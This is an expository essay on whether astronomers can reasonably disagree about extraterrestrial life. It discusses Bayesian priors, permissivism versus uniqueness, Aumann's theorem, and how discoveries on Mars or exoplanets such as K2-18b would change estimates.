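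Expert consensus is usually good evidence because experts have evidence that others lack, but on extraterrestrial life they mostly share the same few facts. If 500 people each had an independent observation with a Bayes factor of 1.1, the combined factor would be about $5 \times 10^{20}$, but if they all had the same observation, it would still be 1.1. One reviewer told Vickers and colleagues, who had surveyed astrobiologists, that the evidence for extraterrestrial life was effectively zero. They replied that indirect evidence counts, such as the number of habitable environments, and concluded that the survey justifies at least moderate confidence in basic life. But an outsider who already knows about those environments learns little from the survey except what astrobiologists' priors are like.

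Astrobiologists distinguish between claims when they have specific data to judge. *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life* (Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, 2025) covered two announcements. When asked whether scientists had probably found life on the exoplanet K2-18b, where a telescope had picked up a possible trace of biological gases, 6.6% agreed and 35% strongly disagreed. For a Martian rock with a potential sign of ancient life, 15.1% agreed and 11% strongly disagreed.

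### The argument for reasonable disagreement

The case that astronomers can reasonably disagree about whether we are alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's posterior follows from their prior and the likelihood.
2. The data barely discriminate between the answers in dispute.
3. No argument singles out one prior as the only rational one.
4. Astronomers with the same evidence can therefore reach very different answers and be equally rational.

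The first premise is Bayes' theorem, but the phrase "the same evidence" is ambiguous because a prior can already include a great deal of other evidence. Two astronomers who know the same facts about the silence may know very different amounts of chemistry. Their disagreement would then be reasonable simply because they have different information.

The second premise is true of some disputes and false of others. The early start of life on Earth hardly helps decide whether life arises on one suitable planet in 20 or only once in the observable universe. But the absence of settlers practically rules out a Milky Way that others have obviously settled, so someone who still believes in such a galaxy can't appeal to this argument.

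Attempts to find an "objective" prior support the third premise, because each required someone to choose a parameter, an experiment or a limit. They do not prove that no uniquely rational prior exists. There may be one that nobody has found, in which case most astronomers are making a mistake that nobody can yet identify. To reach the conclusion, we must also assume that more than one prior is rational if no argument can single one out.

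### Uniqueness and permissivism

Philosophers debate that assumption. According to the *uniqueness thesis*, a body of evidence makes only one attitude towards any claim rational. For someone who assigns probabilities to claims, that attitude is a single number. *Permissivism* is the view that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational attitude. The philosopher Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005. His opponents include Thomas Kelly and Miriam Schoenfield. Kelly summarises a reply to White, "Evidence Can Be Permissive", in *Online Papers*, and Schoenfield opposes uniqueness in *Permission to Believe* (2014).

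Schoenfield's main example, which she takes from Gideon Rosen, is the dispute among palaeontologists about what killed the dinosaurs. They have read the same papers and still disagree, and it seems wrong to call most of them irrational. Following a suggestion by Alvin Goldman, a defender of uniqueness can reply that two people rarely share *all* their evidence. Schoenfield doubts that this explains every case. The evidence that matters about dinosaurs is in books and papers that any palaeontologist can read. And if we count every difference in life experience as relevant, we can no longer say that a palaeontologist knows more about the subject than a philosopher.

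She also argues that uniqueness requires implausible precision. It implies that seeing some exact number of black ravens, such as 28, makes it rational to believe that all ravens are black, while seeing 27 does not. In astronomy, it implies that everything we know supports exactly one probability that the Galaxy contains other life. No known principle of reasoning supplies that number. But a defender of uniqueness can accept that people can only approximate it, and a small margin of error would not make 6% and 94% both reasonable answers.

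White's best-known objection to permissivism involves two pills. Suppose the evidence permits you to believe either that we are alone or that we are not. You could spend years studying the evidence, or you could swallow a pill, chosen at random, that gives you one of the two beliefs. If both beliefs are rational, taking the pill seems as good a way to reach the truth as studying the evidence.

Schoenfield replies that people judge evidence by their own standards, which for a Bayesian include the prior. Each person thinks their own standards are more likely than others to lead to the truth, so they consider a random pill a worse way to form beliefs. They can't justify those standards without relying on them, but defenders of uniqueness have the same problem.

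This reply works better for some researchers than for others. A biologist who has spent a career studying how much in evolution depended on accidents, and so expects intelligence to be rare, thinks this outlook leads to the truth. But many priors in the debate have features that nobody believes in. Balbi and Lingam cut off their priors at $10^{-15}$ to keep the integrals from diverging. If a pill would make them choose $10^{-20}$ instead, they would have little reason to refuse it. Where the answer depends on such a limit, White is right that it is arbitrary.

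Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016) defend uniqueness in *An Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* by asking why we encourage other people to be rational. If everyone who reasons well from the same evidence reaches the same answer, we can rely on other people's conclusions without repeating their work. Under permissivism, readers of the survey would have to know whether astrobiologists' priors resemble their own before relying on the results. This is a real disadvantage, but it does not show that permissivism is false. We may simply be unable to rely on experts for this question as we can for the age of the Earth.

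*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* raises a more damaging objection, arguing that permissivists cannot explain why a particular case is permissive, or how permissive it is. In a typical philosophical example, two people see the same polls, and one gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning while the other gives 70%. Someone might accept that both are reasonable but deny that the same is true of the three astronomers whose median estimates of the number of civilisations differed by 44 orders of magnitude. Permissivism alone sets no limit on how far reasonable estimates can differ, so any limit has to come from the subject itself.

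### What happens when astronomers compare opinions

Two people who start with different opinions might have to give them up once they talk. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Something is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

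To prove this, call the two people Ann and Ben, and consider all the situations compatible with their common knowledge. Ann's private information divides these situations into groups, and she knows which group contains the real one. Her posterior must be the same number, $a$, in every group, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event across all the situations is a weighted average of her posteriors in the groups, so it is also $a$. By the same reasoning, Ben's posterior, $b$, equals the probability of the event across all the situations. That probability is the same for both because they have the same prior, so $a = b$.

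Suppose Ann and Ben both start with a 50% probability that the Galaxy is crowded. Ann has unpublished radio data with a Bayes factor of 1/3 for a crowded galaxy, so her probability falls to 25%. Ben has independent infrared data with a factor of 1/9, so his falls to 10%. When Ben tells Ann his figure, she can work out his Bayes factor from their shared prior. She multiplies her own odds of 1 to 3 by 1/9 and gets 1 to 27, or 3.6%. Ben does the same with her figure, so they reach the same answer without seeing each other's data. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

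The optimist and the agnostic from the first example, by contrast, saw the same silence and agreed on its Bayes factor of 1 to 100, but the optimist ended at 49.7% and the agnostic at 1%. If each knows the other's prior, neither learns anything from hearing the other's posterior, because they could have calculated it themselves. They can keep disagreeing indefinitely without violating Aumann's theorem, which assumes a common prior.

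The theorem is therefore most useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If two astronomers still disagree after talking at length, either they have different priors or at least one doubts that the other is updating correctly. Different information is no longer a good explanation for their disagreement.

People do not seem to change their minds much on this subject. In *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life*, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) questioned 6,114 mostly well-educated people, 95% of whom believed that intelligent extraterrestrials exist. The researchers then told the respondents that 58.2% of astrobiologists think this likely. Among the 5,106 who remembered the figure correctly, the share who said such life "definitely" exists fell from 60.5% to 55.7%, while the share who thought it at least probable stayed near 95%.

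Eldadi and colleagues describe this as "profound resistance", but a small change may have been reasonable. Two-thirds of the participants had already guessed that experts believe in intelligent extraterrestrials, so most of them learned little from the figure. And if astrobiologists have little more evidence than the participants, their opinions should not count for much more than anyone else's.

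### Where the priors came from

Hanson has also argued that people cannot simply accept that their priors differ and leave it there. They have beliefs about how they acquired those priors, and the two sets of beliefs have to fit together. A person's prior for a hypothesis $H$ should satisfy

$$p(H) = q(H \mid \text{I acquired the prior } p)$$

where $q$ is what they would believe if they knew how people come to have priors but not yet which one they themselves had.

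Suppose an astronomer is 90% confident that life is common, but knows she would be only 10% confident if she had trained under a more pessimistic supervisor. Suppose also that, setting her training aside, she would consider it equally likely that life is common or rare. If supervisors' temperaments have nothing to do with how common life is, then which supervisor she had is not evidence either way, and she should be 50% confident. To justify 90%, she would have to believe that her training was nine times as likely to make her an optimist in a universe where life is common as in one where it is rare. Two people who agree about how they acquired their priors should therefore end up with the same prior, and if they still disagree, they must also disagree about whose prior has the better origin.

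This conflicts with Schoenfield's view. She considers a religious believer who learns that she would have weighed the same arguments differently and become an atheist if she had been raised elsewhere. Schoenfield thinks the believer can keep her confidence if both responses to the arguments are rational, because her upbringing did not make her irrational. By the same reasoning, the astronomer could stay at 90%.

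Hanson's requirement seems the better one for the astronomer, because the cause of her belief is unrelated to its subject. Schoenfield shows that she need not be irrational by her own standards, but not why anyone should expect a supervisor's temperament to be a guide to how common life is. A common story is that physicists are optimistic because they think about the size of the universe, while biologists are pessimistic because they think about the accidents of evolution. Vickers and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but they tested for one with a statement that nearly every optimist and pessimist should accept, so they could easily have missed it.

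Hanson's requirement is much easier to meet if a prior sums up what someone knows about chemistry or biology. A chemist who has spent years failing to make nucleic acids copy themselves has reason to think that abiogenesis is difficult. That belief is connected to the truth, because failure is more likely if abiogenesis is difficult. The chemist can also describe the experiments to an astronomer. That part of the prior is evidence, so the two did not start with the same evidence, and Aumann's result suggests that their views should move closer once they share it.

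Optimists have reasons of this kind too. The astronomer Mike Garrett told Hughes that most stars have planets and that simple life arose quickly on Earth, which he called "a key sign that it must be happening elsewhere". Others can examine this reasoning and point out, for example, that life's early start favours rapid abiogenesis by a factor of only about 13.

### Ten conditions or a hundred

In Lacki's model, an outcome that requires $N$ independent conditions, each with even odds, has probability $2^{-N}$. The model can help astronomers who disagree about the answer debate their reasons for it instead. If we apply it to the origin of life, an optimist might think $N$ is 10 and a pessimist might think it is 100. The table uses ten billion habitable planets for the Galaxy and Lacki's count of $4.9 \times 10^{20}$ rocky planets for the observable universe.

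| Conditions | Chance of life per planet | Expected planets with life in the Galaxy | In the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 million | $5 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 33 | $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1.2 | 57 billion |
| 69 | $1.7 \times 10^{-21}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.8 |
| 100 | $7.9 \times 10^{-31}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{-21}$ | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by 27 orders of magnitude on the chance of life, and observations are unlikely to settle this soon. But the two can now compare their lists of conditions for life. The Galaxy probably has other life if the true number of conditions is well below 33, so the pessimist has to defend most of the conditions on the longer list, and the optimist has to explain why at least 67 of those conditions don't belong on it.

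They could dispute whether the conditions are independent. Suppose chemists showed that 60 of the pessimist's conditions follow from one process, such as the repeated drying and refilling of a pool. Those 60 conditions would count as one, and $N$ would fall from 100 to 41. The expected number of planets with life in the observable universe would rise from $4 \times 10^{-10}$ to about 220 million, although the Galaxy would probably still have none apart from Earth.

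They could also dispute the even odds. If each of the 100 conditions has a 90% chance of being met, the probability of life is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000, and the Galaxy should have roughly 270,000 planets with life. Lacki points out that complex systems often have "attractors", states that they tend to reach from almost any starting point, so a condition that looks like a lucky accident may be an attractor.

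The number of attempts needed also depends on whether a planet must meet all the conditions at once. With 100 conditions and even odds on each, a planet that has to meet them all in the same attempt will need about $10^{30}$ attempts on average, but only about 200 if it can keep each condition it meets and then try for the next. Natural selection preserves partial successes in this way once something can reproduce. Laboratory experiments are needed to find out whether chemistry could do the same before life began.

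Comparing lists will not necessarily produce agreement. The pessimist may suspect that life requires conditions nobody has thought of, and the optimist may suspect that life can arise in other ways that require fewer conditions. After arguing about every known condition, they can still disagree about the unknown ones. Permissivism is most plausible here, because neither person has information that the other could use.

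### Reporting a range of priors

If several priors are reasonable, an astronomer can calculate the posterior for each and report the whole range. Statisticians call this *robust Bayesian analysis*. A conclusion is robust if it holds under every prior in the chosen set. Balbi and Lingam's calculation, for example, uses three priors. If the Galaxy had 10,000 habitable planets, the probability of abiogenesis would exceed, with 95% confidence, 0.049, 0.000055 or $3.6 \times 10^{-15}$, depending on the prior. Reporting only one of these limits would give a false impression of how much we know.

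A range of priors can also lead to a definite conclusion. Suppose that every reasonable prior for a crowded galaxy lies between 1% and 99%. If a crowded galaxy has a 1% chance of being silent, the posteriors run from 0.01% to 49.7%, so everyone should agree that a crowded galaxy is less likely than not. If that chance is 50%, the posteriors run from 0.5% to 98%, and we can conclude almost nothing.

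In robust analysis, each person may still have a single prior, and the range only shows how much the choice matters. Supporters of *imprecise probabilities* use the range to describe one person's beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about abiogenesis would then have no single probability for it, just as a person may have no exact opinion about the weight of a stranger's suitcase. This could describe some of the neutral voters in the surveys. In the study of K2-18b and the Martian rock, Vickers and colleagues counted each neutral vote as a probability of 50%, but they note that a neutral voter may instead be declining to speculate.

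Defenders of uniqueness can also use imprecise probabilities to explain cases where the same evidence seems to permit different attitudes. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* mentions the reply that the one rational attitude may be an imprecise one that includes both parties' more specific attitudes. On this view, an astronomer at 6% and one at 94% are both too precise, and both should say "somewhere between 6% and 94%".

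Reporting a range still requires someone to judge which priors to include. A very wide set also makes it impossible to learn. If the set includes every probability between 0 and 1, it will still include all of them after evidence with a Bayes factor of a million, because some priors in the set are extreme enough to outweigh that evidence. In the example, the silence had an effect only because the priors were limited to between 1% and 99%.

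A range of probabilities may also fail to guide decisions. Suppose one bet pays \$15 if the Galaxy is crowded and loses \$10 if it is not, and a second bet has the opposite terms. Someone whose probability for a crowded Galaxy ranges from 0.5% to 98% has no clear reason to accept either bet, since each has an expected loss at one end of the range. But a person who takes both is certain to gain \$5. Supporters of imprecise probabilities need an extra rule to avoid refusing both bets, and they disagree about which rule to use.

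### Priors that permissivism does not excuse

Permissivists claim only that some evidence allows more than one rational response, so they can still reject many priors. They can rule out any prior that would prevent someone who held it from ever accepting a realistic detection, such as one that gives other civilisations zero probability or a log-uniform prior that extends down to $10^{-10^{122}}$.

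An astronomer can also misuse an otherwise acceptable prior, for example by lowering it because of the silence and then updating on the silence again. An astronomer who tries several lower limits and reports only the one that gives a welcome answer is choosing an assumption to fit the conclusion rather than starting from a prior.

People also can't reasonably keep a prior once the argument for it has failed. The pessimist with 100 conditions could reasonably use that number while there was reason to think the conditions were independent. If chemists show that 60 of them come from a single process, the pessimist must either accept a lower number or find a fault in the chemistry.

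## What discovery would bring their answers together?

New chemistry could persuade a pessimist that life requires fewer conditions, but the discovery of a second, independent origin of life would change far more minds. Scientists could find one on Mars, on a planet around another star, or even on Earth, as microbes unrelated to all other known life. They could also produce one in a laboratory. Chen and Kipping left the laboratory case out of their comparison of possible experiments because a repeatable result would be informative enough to make the rest of the paper moot.

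### Life on Mars

Spiegel and Turner explain that discovering a second origin of life would be very informative because we could have existed whether or not life had also begun elsewhere in the galaxy. The discovery would therefore avoid the selection effect that weakens the evidence from Earth, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet with life.

To calculate its value, they suppose that Mars could have produced life for half a billion years, at the same rate $\lambda$ per billion years as the Earth, and that neither planet seeded the other. The likelihood is then the one they used for Earth multiplied by the chance that life also began on Mars:

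$$P(\text{Earth and Mars} \mid \lambda) = \left(1-e^{-0.5\lambda}\right) \times \frac{1-e^{-0.2\lambda}}{1-e^{-3\lambda}}$$

For small $\lambda$, the Earth's part is flat, but the new factor is roughly $\lambda/2$, so every tenfold reduction in $\lambda$ makes life on Mars ten times less probable, however small $\lambda$ already is.

Spiegel and Turner plotted the result only for a log-uniform prior with a minimum of 0.001. The table applies their formula to that prior and others, and gives the probability that life takes more than a billion years on average to begin ($\lambda$ below 1).

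| Prior | Smallest $\lambda$ allowed | From Earth alone | With an independent origin on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | $10^{-3}$ | 9% | 1% |
| Log-uniform | $10^{-11}$ | 24% | 1% |
| Log-uniform | $10^{-22}$ | 38% | 1% |
| Uniform in $1/\lambda$ | $10^{-3}$ | 99.4% | 45% |
| Uniform in $1/\lambda$ | $10^{-22}$ | Practically 100% | 84% |

The lower limit of the log-uniform prior no longer matters, because very low rates become very unlikely. With a minimum of $10^{-22}$, the chance that $\lambda$ is below 0.01 falls from 33% to 0.006%.

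The pessimist whose prior is uniform in $1/\lambda$ is harder to convince, because that prior favours small values of $\lambda$ so strongly that one discovery only partly offsets it. Finding another independent origin of life, on a world with the same chance of life as Mars, would lower both of the pessimist's figures to about 8%.

All this assumes that life on Mars began independently of life on Earth. Rocks blasted off one planet can land on the other, which is why Chen and Kipping left Mars out of their analysis. Suppose life from Earth had a 10% chance of reaching Mars and surviving there. Finding life on Mars would then favour a high $\lambda$ over a tiny one by at most 10 to 1, and the 1% in the third row of the table would become 7%. The discovery would have its full effect only if biologists could show that the Martian organisms had a separate origin.

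### One living planet among the nearby stars

Life on a planet around another star is much less likely to share our ancestry. Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, calculated what we would learn from finding it. A biosignature is a remotely detectable sign of life, such as a gas in a planet's atmosphere. They assume the Galaxy has ten billion habitable planets, about 3,500 of them within 100 light years. They let $k$ be the expected number of planets in the Galaxy with biosignatures.

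Their three priors have the same shapes as those Balbi and Lingam later used to analyse the existence of life on Earth. That evidence hardly changed strong opinions. Detecting a biosignature elsewhere would have a much larger effect. The next table shows the probability that more than 100,000 planets in the Galaxy have biosignatures, after a perfect survey of every habitable planet within 100 light years. It uses Balbi and Grimaldi's formulas, with $k$ between $10^{-5}$ and $10^8$.

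| Prior on $k$ | Before the survey | If it finds none | If it finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (uniform) | 99.9% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Agnostic (log-uniform) | 23% | 11% | 97% |
| Pessimistic (proportional to $1/k^2$) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 11% |

One detection would make the agnostic agree with the optimist and raise the pessimist's probability about a billionfold. Finding nothing would change their answers much less, because 3,500 planets are a small part of the Galaxy. The agnostic's 97% also holds with a lower minimum for $k$, for the same reason that the lower limit stopped mattering for Mars.

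This result would be weaker if life could spread between stars. If organisms commonly travelled about a thousand light years, the neighbouring biosphere might share its origin with ours, and the rest of the Galaxy could still be empty. Balbi and Grimaldi found that if life spreads readily over such distances, a detection may add nothing to the case for abundant life.

The same calculation works for civilisations. The three astronomers whose priors for $p$ had different lower limits still disagreed widely about the chance that $p$ was below $10^{-10}$. Suppose they confirmed one civilisation among 1,000 new planets. The probability of finding one is roughly proportional to $p$, so all three would lower that chance to about one in a million. They reached the same figure earlier by adopting the self-indication assumption, but with a confirmed signal they would not need a disputed rule about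 observers. Finding life on Mars could not do this, because it would not show how often microbial life gives rise to civilisations with radio telescopes.

### When the detection might be wrong

These results assume that everyone accepts the detection. Balbi and Grimaldi allow for mistakes by adding a probability $\varepsilon$ that the survey would report a biosignature whatever the truth is. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the agnostic's 97% drops to 80%. The pessimist's 11% drops to about one in a billion, because on that prior a false alarm is far more probable than a real biosphere.

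K2-18b, a planet orbiting a red dwarf about 120 light years away, is the best-known current example. The James Webb Space Telescope picked up a possible trace of dimethyl sulfide in its atmosphere, a gas that on Earth is produced almost entirely by ocean life. In June, Parolari (2026), in *El James Webb parecía haber encontrado en K2-18b la señal química*, reported that independent teams could not confirm either dimethyl sulfide or the related dimethyl disulfide, and that the signal can vanish depending on how researchers process the data. In August, Brown (2026), in *On Earth, dimethyl sulfide is produced overwhelmingly by life in the oceans*, still described it as a disputed candidate. Studies published this year have not settled whether the molecule is there or whether it could form without life.

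Both doubts limit the Bayes factor. Suppose a lifeless K2-18b had a one-in-five chance of producing data like these, through either the data processing or non-biological chemistry. The data could then favour life by at most 5 to 1. Someone who had put the chance of life there at 50% could raise it to at most 83%, and someone who had started at 0.1% could raise it to at most 0.5%. More telescope time could settle whether the gas is present, but if it is, astronomers will then argue about where it came from.

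Researchers may also be wrong about how often lifeless planets produce apparent signs of life, because they can only count the ways they have thought of. Kipping gives the example of phosphine, which chemists proposed in 2020 as a biosignature with no known non-living source on rocky planets. Soon afterwards another team reported it on Venus, and researchers have since suggested several ways it could form without life, including reactions of volcanic minerals and reactions driven by sunlight.

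### How many planets would be convincing?

Kipping's 2026 paper therefore treats the rate of imitation as unknown. Let $f$ be the fraction of planets where life produces the biosignature, and $C$ the chance that something else produces it on any given planet. A planet lacks the biosignature only if neither happens, so the chance of a positive result is

$$1-(1-f)(1-C)$$

The two unknowns enter in exactly the same way. If every planet in a survey tests positive, $C$ close to 1 explains this as well as $f$ close to 1 does. With uniform priors on both, the Bayes factor in favour of some planets having life, against none having it, after $N$ positives from $N$ planets is

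$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

This sum grows extremely slowly. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory would survey about 25 Earth-like planets, and even if all 25 tested positive, the factor would be only 3.9. Strong evidence requires a factor of 10, which would take 12,366 planets. Kipping's own uniform-outcomes priors would require about 67 trillion. These are best cases because they assume the telescope makes no errors.

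The huge numbers come from the small part of the prior where $C$ is close to 1. If astronomers could be sure that $C$ was no higher than 0.9, they would need only 14 positive planets. A cap of 0.99 would require 83, and a cap of 0.9999 would require 2,165. Kipping doubts that anyone could justify one such cap over another, so he prefers not to set one.

But it takes very little evidence to discredit values of $C$ near 1. Suppose astronomers had one control planet that they knew was lifeless, with the same $C$ as the others and no biosignature. In Kipping's model with uniform priors, the Bayes factor after $N$ positives would then be $N+1$, so nine planets would be enough instead of 12,366. The conclusion that 25 planets could never provide strong evidence therefore depends on having no information about lifeless planets. Kipping accepts that controls would solve the problem but doubts that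 astronomers can find good ones. Planets outside the habitable zone would have different chemistry, and so perhaps a different $C$, and some might have life.

### Comparing two groups of planets

In Kipping's alternative, astronomers would divide their sample into two groups, chosen so that life should be more common in one but imitations should be equally common in both. A large difference between the groups would then be hard to explain without life. Astronomers wouldn't need a planet known to be lifeless.

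Suppose 8 of 24 planets test positive. In a single sample with uniform priors, this result favours the absence of life by 2.3 to 1. If the planets form two groups of 12 and all eight positives are in one group, the same formulas favour life by about 18 to 1, because a single imitation rate would rarely produce such an uneven split.

With two groups of 12, each group has 13 possible counts, giving 169 possible outcomes. Kipping found that 40 of them (24%) would give strong evidence for life, generally those where the groups differed by at least seven positives. Another 21 would give strong evidence that there was no life, so 36% would be conclusive in either direction. With 76 or more planets, at least half of the outcomes would give strong evidence for life, and with 56 or more, at least half would be conclusive in either direction.

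These percentages give every outcome equal weight, so they are not the probability that a survey would succeed. If life is equally common in both groups, dividing the sample adds no information. If life is rare in both, most planets will test negative and the groups will hardly differ.

A suitable division is also hard to find. Anything that makes life more common in one group is likely to affect the planets' chemistry, and therefore the imitations. Kipping tentatively suggests comparing planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone with planets that share it with another Earth-sized planet. If life can spread between neighbours, it should be more common in the second group, while there is no obvious reason for imitations to differ. But nobody knows whether enough such systems exist near the Sun, and astronomers could misclassify them by missing a planet or misjudging the edge of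 the zone. Anyone who doubts that life spreads between planets also has no reason to expect the groups to differ.

### What a survey that finds nothing would show

Imitations matter much less when a survey finds no biosignatures, because there is no signal they could have produced. With a uniform prior on $f$, the Bayes factor for no life after $N$ planets without biosignatures is $N+1$, so nine such planets are enough for strong evidence. A Jeffreys prior requires 32, more than the planned 25. Neither number depends on whether astronomers know the imitation rate. Kipping's uniform-outcomes prior requires 99.

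In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) asked how many empty planets astronomers would have to observe before the choice of prior stopped mattering. They compared five priors from the Beta family, ranging from an optimistic one based on the Solar System to one that puts nearly all its weight close to 0 and 1. With 20 to 50 perfect observations, the conclusions were nearly independent of the prior. After about 40, all five gave at least a 99.9% probability that $f$ was below 0.15. Limits of 0.2 and 0.1 at the same level of confidence would take about 40 and 80 planets, respectively.

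Imperfect observations are a bigger obstacle than a small sample. If half the planets don't belong in the sample, astronomers can compensate by observing twice as many. But if they might be wrong about one in five of the planets they call lifeless, the upper limit on $f$ can never fall below 0.4, however many they observe. In Angerhausen and colleagues' model, even a 5% rate of such errors is a bigger problem than a sample in which half the planets don't belong.

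Arney, Parenteau and colleagues (2026), in *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO): Living Worlds Working Group*, note that for about a billion years in the middle of Earth's history, the atmosphere may have had as little as 0.1% of today's oxygen. The best sign of life for a distant telescope to detect, and perhaps the only one, would have been ozone absorbing ultraviolet light. Astronomers using a telescope that could not observe in the ultraviolet might have concluded that Earth was lifeless.

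If the mission finds no biosignatures, its planners want to be able to conclude that fewer than 10% of candidate planets have an observable biosphere. According to a companion paper, *Habitable Worlds Observatory Living Worlds Working Group* (2026), if a tenth of the candidates were twins of the Earth at random ages, astronomers would have to observe 33 candidates to have a 95% chance of seeing a biosignature. They would need that many partly because 11% of the twins would be too young to have life. If they found no biosignatures, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the fraction is below 10%. A galaxy with ten billion habitable planets could still have nearly a billion living worlds.

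Angerhausen and colleagues therefore found agreement about whether life is common, but not about how rare it might be. After 40 empty planets, the chance that $f$ is below $10^{-10}$ would be about four in a billion with their uniform prior and 91% with their most pessimistic one. Kipping's nine planets have the same limitation. They count as strong evidence only because the uniform prior gives a high probability to life being common if it exists at all. With a log-uniform prior on $f$ down to $10^{-10}$, nine empty planets would favour the hypothesis of no life by only 1.14 to 1, and strong evidence would require about 600 million empty planets.
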